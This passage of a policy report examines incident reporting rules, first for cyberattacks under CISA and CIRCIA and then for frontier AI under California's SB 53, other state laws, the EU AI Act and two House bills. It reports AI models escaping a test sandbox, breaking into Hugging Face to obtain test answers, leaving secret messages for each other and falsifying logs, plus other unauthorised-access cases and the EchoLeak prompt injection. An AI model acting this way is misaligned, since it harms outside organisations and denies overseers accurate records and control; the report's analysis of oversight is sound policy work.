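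CISA also gives researchers who send it tips more feedback than CIRCIA requires it to give victims who report incidents. It tells the researchers what happened as a result of their tips, without naming anyone. With little effort, it could send the same kind of short message to organisations that file compulsory reports.

No public account seems to trace one victim's report to the government through to a named organisation that used the resulting warning to block an attack. By the time CISA announced its pre-ransomware notification programme in March 2023, it had warned more than 60 organisations, and many of them stopped the attack before losing data, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts*. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) identifies the organisations only by sector. An organisation that escaped ransomware has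 little reason to publicise it, so the lack of a named case does not mean the warnings failed.

In the closest documented case, the report went to a company instead of a government. In 2023, the State Department's report of strange access to its mailboxes led Microsoft to find the other victims and shut the hackers out. Microsoft controlled the affected service and could fix it for everyone, which a government agency usually can't.

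### Statistics that are hard to use

Aggregate reports should be judged by whether they help a company or a minister decide where to spend money next year, not by whether they stop a current attack.

ENISA publishes anonymised totals of incidents reported across the EU. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national response team, criticises these totals in *Incident Reporting* (2026). For years, system failures were by far the most common cause of reported incidents, but malicious actions overtook them in 2025. ENISA's charts don't show whether attacks increased or the new NIS2 rules changed which incidents organisations report.

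Lendl found in Austria's data that voluntary reports involve malicious activity far more often than compulsory ones. A change in the mix of reports could therefore look like a rise in attacks. Suppose 30% of compulsory reports and 80% of voluntary ones concern attacks. With 100 compulsory and 20 voluntary reports, attacks make up 38% of the total. If voluntary reports rise to 100, that share rises to 55%, even though the compulsory reports haven't changed.

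Countries may also apply the rules so differently that a small one with low thresholds counts for more in the totals than several large ones. Lendl concludes that the totals are not "fit for decision making". The suggested remedies are inexpensive. ENISA could separate voluntary from compulsory reports, adjust for population, and count from the month when each country's NIS2 law took effect. NIS2 also requires ENISA to share its findings every six months with groups of national officials and response teams, but not with the organisations that reported.

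Australia's annual threat report has a similar weakness. In 2024–25, the average self-reported cost of a cybercrime to large businesses rose 219%, to about A$202,700. A few very expensive attacks could cause such a jump, and a company cannot tell from an average which defence to improve. The Australian Signals Directorate's direct tip-offs give recipients something more specific to act on.

### Why useful information gets stuck

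Agencies classify information partly to hide how they obtained it. If a foreign spy learns that an intelligence service knows which server he uses, the service may lose its access. The Treasury told the interagency review that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful. When those agencies declassified it, they often removed the context. The Commerce and Justice departments had no practical way to move indicators from secret systems to the ordinary networks that needed protection.

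CISA has largely stopped sharing classified indicators, having decided that the results did not justify the cost in technology and staff. It shared 2,315 with a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024. It still granted 396 security clearances to people in the private sector in 2024, up from 256 the year before. Clearances allow people to attend secret briefings, but engineers can't enter what they hear there into an ordinary firewall.

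Private sources also need protection. CISA follows the restrictions that researchers place on their tips, so it may not be able to tell a victim how it knows about an intruder. Some recipients suspect a scam, as happened when Microsoft sent warnings in 2023. A warning could often leave out the source and still state what to look for, when the attacker last used it and what to do. Recipients could verify the message by calling a CISA adviser they already know.

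Another problem is that reports designed for supervision may lack the information other firms need to defend themselves. A supervisor learns from DORA's first notice, for instance, that a payment service is down, but the notice may contain nothing that would help another bank. By the time a later report includes indicators of the attack, the attacker may have moved on.

GAO reported in 2024 that CISA would have to hire staff to review, analyse and share CIRCIA reports. At about 70 reports a day, a 20-minute first look at each would take about 23 hours, so CISA would need one analyst on duty around the clock, which takes about five people. Most of the work comes afterwards, when analysts must confirm a pattern, agree with the victim on what they can share and write a warning that engineers can use.

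### What the United States has lost since 2025

CISA has lost many of the people who might do this work. In October 2026, it was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). It has had no Senate-confirmed director during President Trump's second term. In November 2026, Trump tried a second time to fill the post, choosing a cybersecurity executive from the data company Palantir. *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller, 2026) reports that the nomination could struggle in the Senate.

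The ransomware warnings depended unusually heavily on Stern. In late 2025, the Department of Homeland Security told Stern to take a job at the federal disaster agency in Boston or resign, and Stern resigned on 19 December. CISA says the programme continues, and a person familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was preparing several employees to take over. Others doubted that Stern's relationships with researchers would transfer, and private groups that supplied much of the information were reconsidering how to work with CISA. Sharing the work among several employees would make the programme less dependent on one person, but they would still need tips to send warnings.

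The government also stopped the work of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose review of the Microsoft intrusion had shown what a full investigation could reveal. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. In a memo, it cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies.

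In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, MeriTalk reported. In September, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) called the board vital but argued that the administration could improve on its original design.

No public body seems to have taken over the board's investigations. CIRCIA would partly fill the gap by requiring CISA to review significant incidents. But CISA relies on large technology companies for information, so it may hesitate to criticise them as openly as the board criticised Microsoft. The board included outside experts, although it was not fully independent because CISA managed and funded it. CISA promises closer partnerships and earlier action against threats in its new strategic plan, but both will be hard to deliver with fewer staff.

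### CISA's case for reports

CISA says incident reports let it identify new campaigns and warn potential targets, according to Mascellino. It has the advantage of seeing incidents across sectors. If an attacker broke into one company in each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each sector's information-sharing centre would see at most one case, while CISA could see all 16.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The ransomware warnings show that CISA can act quickly on good information, but AIS shows that it can also collect and forward millions of items without knowing whether anyone uses them. CIRCIA's monthly briefings to Congress must summarise the known uses of compulsory reports, so they should help to show which pattern those reports follow. The first briefing is due within 60 days of the final rule taking effect. CISA may reuse the unclassified parts in its quarterly public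 reports, which would let the organisations that filed see how their reports were used.

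## What must frontier AI developers report, and how did the rules fare in 2026?

California's reporting law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Within seven months, an AI company's models had broken into another company's systems, and the state decided that the law did not require a report.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That many operations would take about three months on 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and very few companies can afford this.

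These companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

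A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

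The first three kinds of incident all require actual harm, so if a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt as a result.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, whereas CIRCIA would require supplemental reports.

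The reporting section, reproduced in full by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The section has no limits like CIRCIA's on using a report in court or for enforcement.

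Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, failing to report can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour. The penalty applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller ones have the same duty to report, but this section sets no fine if they don't.

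Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can file too.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois bill was then awaiting the governor's signature, but by July Arnold and Llerena (2026) counted it as an existing law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadlines do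 not make any more incidents reportable.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

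A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

| Rule | First report due | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
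|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the code's deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

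### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

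Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI later told California legislators that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

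### Was it a critical safety incident?

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report. No one had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the first three kinds of incident. The remaining kind was deception, and they found each part of its definition uncertain.

The first question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. They got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, though they may only have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

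The next question is whether OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit this behaviour. The law excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack inside a controlled environment, so Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably met. The exclusion would fit an earlier test at Anthropic much better, in which a researcher challenged a model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, although even that model went further than the researcher had asked.

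The last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, seemed the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase the potential damage, and that this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But there is a reasonable argument that it met the requirement, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and this incident involved both. The deception category also requires that an incident demonstrate increased risk, so the harm itself can be small.

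If each of these three parts had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22%, and a lawyer could honestly advise the company not to report.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that, without a thorough investigation, a company often cannot tell whether its models were deceptive or what an incident implies about future risk. Under the law, whether a company must report depends on those answers, although reports are meant to help find them. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

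In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident that strengthened the case for deception, but California had already given its answer. According to Mission Local, the report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much easier to call deception than breaking out of a test environment.

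### The hearing on 10 August

Two committees of the California Assembly had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asks whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who heads its homeland security division, gave no number but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold."

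Snow did not explain which part of the definition the incident did not meet. Bauer-Kahan then asked about the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and neither of them discussed deception, the only category that could plausibly have applied. It is therefore unclear whether the state had analysed the incident as closely as Arnold and Llerena did.

Snow acknowledged that the government had learned of the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures rather than legally required reports. His office had since briefed developers on what SB 53 requires and had started writing procedures for handling reports. Bauer-Kahan thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would have produced.

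She was probably right about the content, since OpenAI's public account went well beyond the law's four items. If OpenAI had discovered its models' role only on the day of its announcement, a report would not have been due until 5 August. Any report would also have been confidential. Arnold and Llerena add that a four-item report need not include how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

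Snow told the committees that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Those events were near misses, which SB 53 does not cover unless they meet the deception test.

Cal OES later defended the law to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That describes the text fairly, and the limit is sensible for an ordinary data theft at an AI company. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that reporting would help the government respond if models developed advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. An unplanned attack by models on an outside company seems close to what the legislature wanted reported.

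Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required reports within 72 hours, including when a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, even if no one was hurt. But such behavior would have been reportable only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument under SB 1047.

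### What Anthropic and Meta found

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 logs of its own hacking tests. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the hearing that it had found three cases in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. The organisations had names similar to those of the invented targets in the test. Anthropic said that no customer data was affected and that it had stopped the testing and notified the victims.

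OpenAI's disclosure served the purpose of incident reporting by leading another company, Anthropic, to find three incidents it had missed. There was only about one for every 47,000 logs, and Anthropic might never have looked for them otherwise.

They fit SB 53's deception category even less well than OpenAI's incident did:

| Part of the definition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Uncertain in July; more likely after the report of faked logs | Doubtful, because the access was already open |
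| The evaluation was not designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably met | Probably met |
| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Harder to show, because the models used very basic techniques |

Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models, so reporting that case would have been voluntary whatever the model had done.

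Meta also disclosed that its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website, Mission Local reports. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, though it had been praised for its openness at the hearing a month before the Reuters report. This weakens Bauer-Kahan's case for relying on voluntary disclosure.

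Outside investigators have not supplied the missing information. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to material covering only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which could compel OpenAI to provide more.

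### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure them better throughout development.

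Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost of the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That would be a serious problem if the rules applied to every start-up, but it matters less while they cover only companies that can afford 10^26 operations. Kimura is also concerned that they could later reach more companies.

The proposal closest to incident reporting comes from OpenAI's head of global affairs. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model circumvents without permission during development or testing. The duty would apply if the model materially accessed, changed or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

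A company could apply this test much sooner than SB 53's, because this one does not depend on deception, injury or catastrophic risk. It would have covered Anthropic's three cases and probably the attack on Hugging Face. But the notice would go to the victim, not to the government. The test would also miss a model that escaped without breaking into anyone else's systems. OpenAI had disclosed such a case on 20 July, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

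Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but says OpenAI is still working out which ones. OpenAI is developing its own framework for reporting incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions.

California does not appear to have changed the reporting threshold. The four state bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them, concern independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed getting enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

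### Two bills in Congress

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would set national reporting rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. They would have 72 hours to report once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it poses an imminent danger to life. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more information than California does.

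The attack on Hugging Face looks like a loss of control, but the bill does not define that term. At the August hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said whether a loss of control has occurred depends on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. OpenAI's models were still trying to pass their test, so the company could argue that it had not lost control of them. A definition based on whether a model left its permitted environment would be easier to apply.

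The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would allow seven days for reporting but cover much more. Its text is dated 23 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. It would require reports when a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, bypass safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. Attempts to steal model weights would count if they could credibly have succeeded.

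Like SB 53, the bill has an exception for evaluations, but it is narrower. It applies only if the evaluation alone caused the behaviour and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly once in use. OpenAI would have found it difficult to rely on this exception after its models attacked a real company.

The bill also covers near misses, but only when something other than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm. For example, a developer would have to report a model's attack on a power company that failed because the target happened to be offline. This clause would not apply if the developer's monitoring stopped the attack, although the attempt itself might still be reportable.

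Its broadest triggers would require a developer to report capabilities that could materially accelerate serious cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, even if nobody had used them. Most new frontier models might meet the cyber test, which would make incident reports more like routine notices of each release.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those using more than 10^26 operations | Those the Secretary of Commerce designates by regulation |
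| First report | 72 hours | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing danger |
| Later reports | Developers may amend | Compulsory when important new information emerges |
| Near misses | No separate category | Covered if the developer's safeguards did not prevent the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

Moran's bill copies CIRCIA's FOIA exemption and privilege rule. It also includes a version of CIRCIA's evidence rule that protects only the developer that filed the report. Governments could use the reported information to prevent harm, but not to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty.

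Neither bill had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft would have given developers 15 days to report and, for three years, suspended state laws on AI model development, probably including SB 53.

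In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027, using the same definition of an incident that California applied when it decided OpenAI's case did not qualify.

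## Which design lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

Most cyber reporting rules assume that the organisation filing the report is the victim. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI held many of the facts a government would want. Some lessons from cybersecurity still apply despite this difference, others need changes, and a few do not carry over.

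### Four differences

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cybersecurity incident as one in which an attacker exploits a weakness in a system and harms whoever runs it. For AI, the paper distinguishes security, which protects a model from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the model. A developer is a victim when a spy steals its model's weights, and the source of the hazard when its model attacks another company. It may be both if a hacker hides instructions on a web page and its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) follows them.

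| | Typical cyber reporter | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Victim | Victim, source of the hazard, or both |
| Number of reporters | 316,000 under CIRCIA's proposal | A handful |
| When the key events happen | After an attacker gets in | Often during testing, before anyone is hurt |
| Hardest fact to establish | What the attacker took | Why the model acted as it did |

The number of developers may not stay small. Laws such as SB 53 count the computation used in training, but a model can also gain ability by computing for longer each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference during use. Expert advisers to California's governor anticipated this kind of problem in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer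 and colleagues, 2025), which advised lawmakers to make it possible to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

### Triggers that do not depend on motive

In the payments case, the best triggers were facts the company knew on the first evening. This matters even more for AI, because a developer can see from its logs that a model has contacted an outside server but may need weeks to decide whether the model deceived anyone.

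*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applies them to ten cases. The criteria leave out intent because officials can rarely establish it during a first assessment and don't need it to decide. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. Under the criteria, stolen model weights, loss of developer control and help with weapons of mass destruction likewise need international attention, even if no harm has occurred yet. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

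CIRCIA's exclusion of ordinary breakdowns should not carry over to frontier AI, because a model can cause an incident without anyone having acted unlawfully. DORA, which covers both attacks and accidents, is a better example to follow.

A fixed list of reportable incidents will miss kinds that nobody has thought of. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that models may show unexpected abilities after release, which can lead to new types of incident. A law could add a general clause for any event in which a model gets around a control its developer relied on, and could also let a regulator update the list.

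The industry's main objection is that broad or vague definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, makes this case in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The objection is strong for CIRCIA but weaker for frontier AI. If six developers each filed 20 notices a month, an agency would receive 1,440 a year, compared with the 25,000 that CISA expects. At half a day per notice, three or four analysts could study them all, though the agency would have to compete with the developers to hire those analysts.

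Some harms can't be tied to a single reportable event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single conversation marks the start of an incident, and a rule that required a report for any harm would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track fraud losses and issue an alert when they exceed a set level. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. This monitoring would be a separate duty because incident reporting is poorly suited to a steady rate of harm.

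### A rule in two stages

Suppose a law requires a developer to send a short notice within 72 hours of learning any of these facts:

- Someone without permission has copied or gained access to the weights of a frontier model that is not public.
- A model has acted outside the environment its developer set for it, or has entered another organisation's system without that organisation's consent.
- A model has disabled, bypassed or falsified a log or monitor in real use.
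- A user has received substantial help from a model with an attack on critical infrastructure or with a weapon of mass destruction.

Within 30 days, the developer sends a fuller report on the cause, any deception and the harm that could have followed. Officials then grade the incident as serious or minor. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar sequence for cases where a detailed early report would interfere with containment.

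On Monday morning, an engineer finds that a contractor's account has copied an unreleased model to an outside server. SB 53 would not require a report because the theft has caused no harm, but the two-stage rule would require a notice by Thursday morning. The fuller report would explain who took the weights and whether the thief has the hardware to run the model. Officials would probably grade the theft as serious even if the thief has done nothing yet, because the developer cannot recall the copy.

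If a model in a hacking test leaves its test environment through a connection that an engineer left open and reads files on a university's server, the log entry is enough to require a notice. The developer does not first have to decide whether it has lost control of the model. The incident would be minor if investigators later found that the model had treated the server as part of the test and read only public files, but serious if the model had also falsified its logs. If one faulty environment lets out 700 agents, the developer files one notice covering them all because they share a cause, much as DORA groups recurring incidents.

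When a criminal uses a public chatbot to write phishing emails, the developer closes the account and includes the case in a periodic total, because such misuse is too common to justify a notice each time. An attack on power companies would be handled differently. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, and their criteria called for immediate escalation.

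| Event | Under SB 53 | Notice within 72 hours? | What the fuller report settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no harm | Not reportable | Yes | Who has the model and what they can do with it |
| Model enters a university's server | Reportable only if it meets the deception test | Yes | Cause, any concealment and possible harm |
| User writes phishing emails | Not reportable | No | Nothing, as it appears only in a total |
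| User attacks power companies | Reportable only if a catastrophic risk causes harm | Yes, if the model gave substantial help | How much the model contributed |

People could still disagree about what counts as "substantial help" under the rule, and a developer could try to avoid notices by giving its test models very wide permissions. The reference to another organisation's consent limits that tactic, because a developer cannot give its models permission to enter a university's server.

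### Near misses

Compulsory reporting of failed attacks worked poorly in the electricity industry, where companies decided for themselves what counted as an attempt. AI developers are better placed, since they set the limits on their own tests and can log what their models do. Lawmakers also have more reason to want these reports from AI developers. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry", in which developers are often the only people who can see a hazard before it causes harm and have the least incentive to report it.

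Reporting should still depend on whether a control failed. A law can ignore a model's attempt to open a blocked connection if the model then stops, because the attempt resembles a failed password guess. The law should require a notice when a model escapes containment, even if it finds nothing valuable.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses and fears that a broad reporting duty would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its concern is reasonable, even though its members would bear the duty, because a developer that tests more will find more problems. Suppose one company runs 100,000 tests and reports ten escapes, while another runs 1,000 tests and reports one. The first reports ten times as many escapes, though its escape rate is a tenth of the second's. If the public sees only the counts, the careful company looks worse and has a reason to test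 less.

Reports should therefore state how much testing they are based on. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that incident counts cannot measure risk without figures for how much people use a system and how often they report its failures. California has much of this information for self-driving cars because companies must report collisions and the state has records of the miles driven. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles driven might be the number of test runs or hours of operation. The law would also need to set minimum standards for testing and monitoring, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

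### Deadlines and contents

Staged reporting carries over almost unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes a finished investigation. This is a good reason to keep the first notice short, but not to delay it. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including the attack on Hugging Face, could allow more relaxed deadlines. That may be right for the full account, but the victim needs to know quickly who is responsible, because the developer can stop its own model and has logs of what the model did.

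The reporting form needs larger changes. MITRE ATT&CK could describe how a model broke into a server, but it was not designed to record the instructions the model received or the tools it could use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of agent incidents into three kinds: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how it handled the task.

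One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could not tell from the public account whether Copilot had failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's own, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway, and the two faults would need different fixes.

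Ezell and colleagues would put the model's exact version, its tools and edited logs in the report. The developer would keep the complete logs and the model's reasoning traces (the text it produces while working through a task) and provide them to investigators on request. This division would also limit what a break-in at the agency could expose. But reasoning traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs may run out before anyone notices the corruption.

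Healey's advice to start from the decision still applies, because AI researchers have not agreed on what reports are for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing definitions and reporting schemes, lists the purpose of reports among the unsolved questions. A report meant to explain an incident needs far more technical detail than one meant to show which incidents deserve investigation. The paper's template lets reporters mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and uses a reference number to link the first report to later ones.

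### Developers and the companies that use their models

In the MOVEit thefts, the software maker could find the flaw, while its customers learned whose data had been stolen. Knowledge of AI incidents is similarly divided, but among more parties, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. The company that trained the model may never hear that a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice.

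Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing what happens to their AI or its output downstream, though the other developers may do more than they publish. The review also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers therefore need a way to hear from customers.

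As in cybersecurity, the developer can explain the cause once, and customers can add the harm they saw under the same reference number. But requiring every business that uses a chatbot to report could create as many reporters as CIRCIA. Customers could instead report serious harm to the developer, which would notify the authority if several cases seemed to have the same cause. Because a developer might play down complaints, customers should also be able to go directly to the authority, as members of the public already can in California.

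Relying on developers to report incidents does not work for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer often cannot see who is using the model and cannot withdraw the copies, so reports have to come from whoever runs the model or suffers the harm.

### Six reporters cannot hide in a total

Cyber laws often keep individual reports confidential and have agencies publish anonymised totals. California will do the same for AI incidents from 2027. But frontier AI has so few developers that the totals can reveal who reported.

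Statistical agencies often withhold a figure unless at least three organisations contributed to it. If six developers must report, and each has a 20% chance of reporting a given type of incident in a year, the state could publish the figure for that type only about 10% of the time under this rule. With 6,000 reporters and the same 20% chance, it could almost always publish.

If the state publishes anyway, readers can narrow down which developer was involved. Suppose the summary lists one theft of model weights. An outsider who knows nothing else has a one-in-six chance of guessing which of the six developers was the victim. If four developers have told investors that they had no thefts, the chance rises to one in two. If one of the remaining two unexpectedly postponed a release that spring, many people will assume it was the victim. The victim's rivals will guess more accurately than the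 public because each can also rule itself out.

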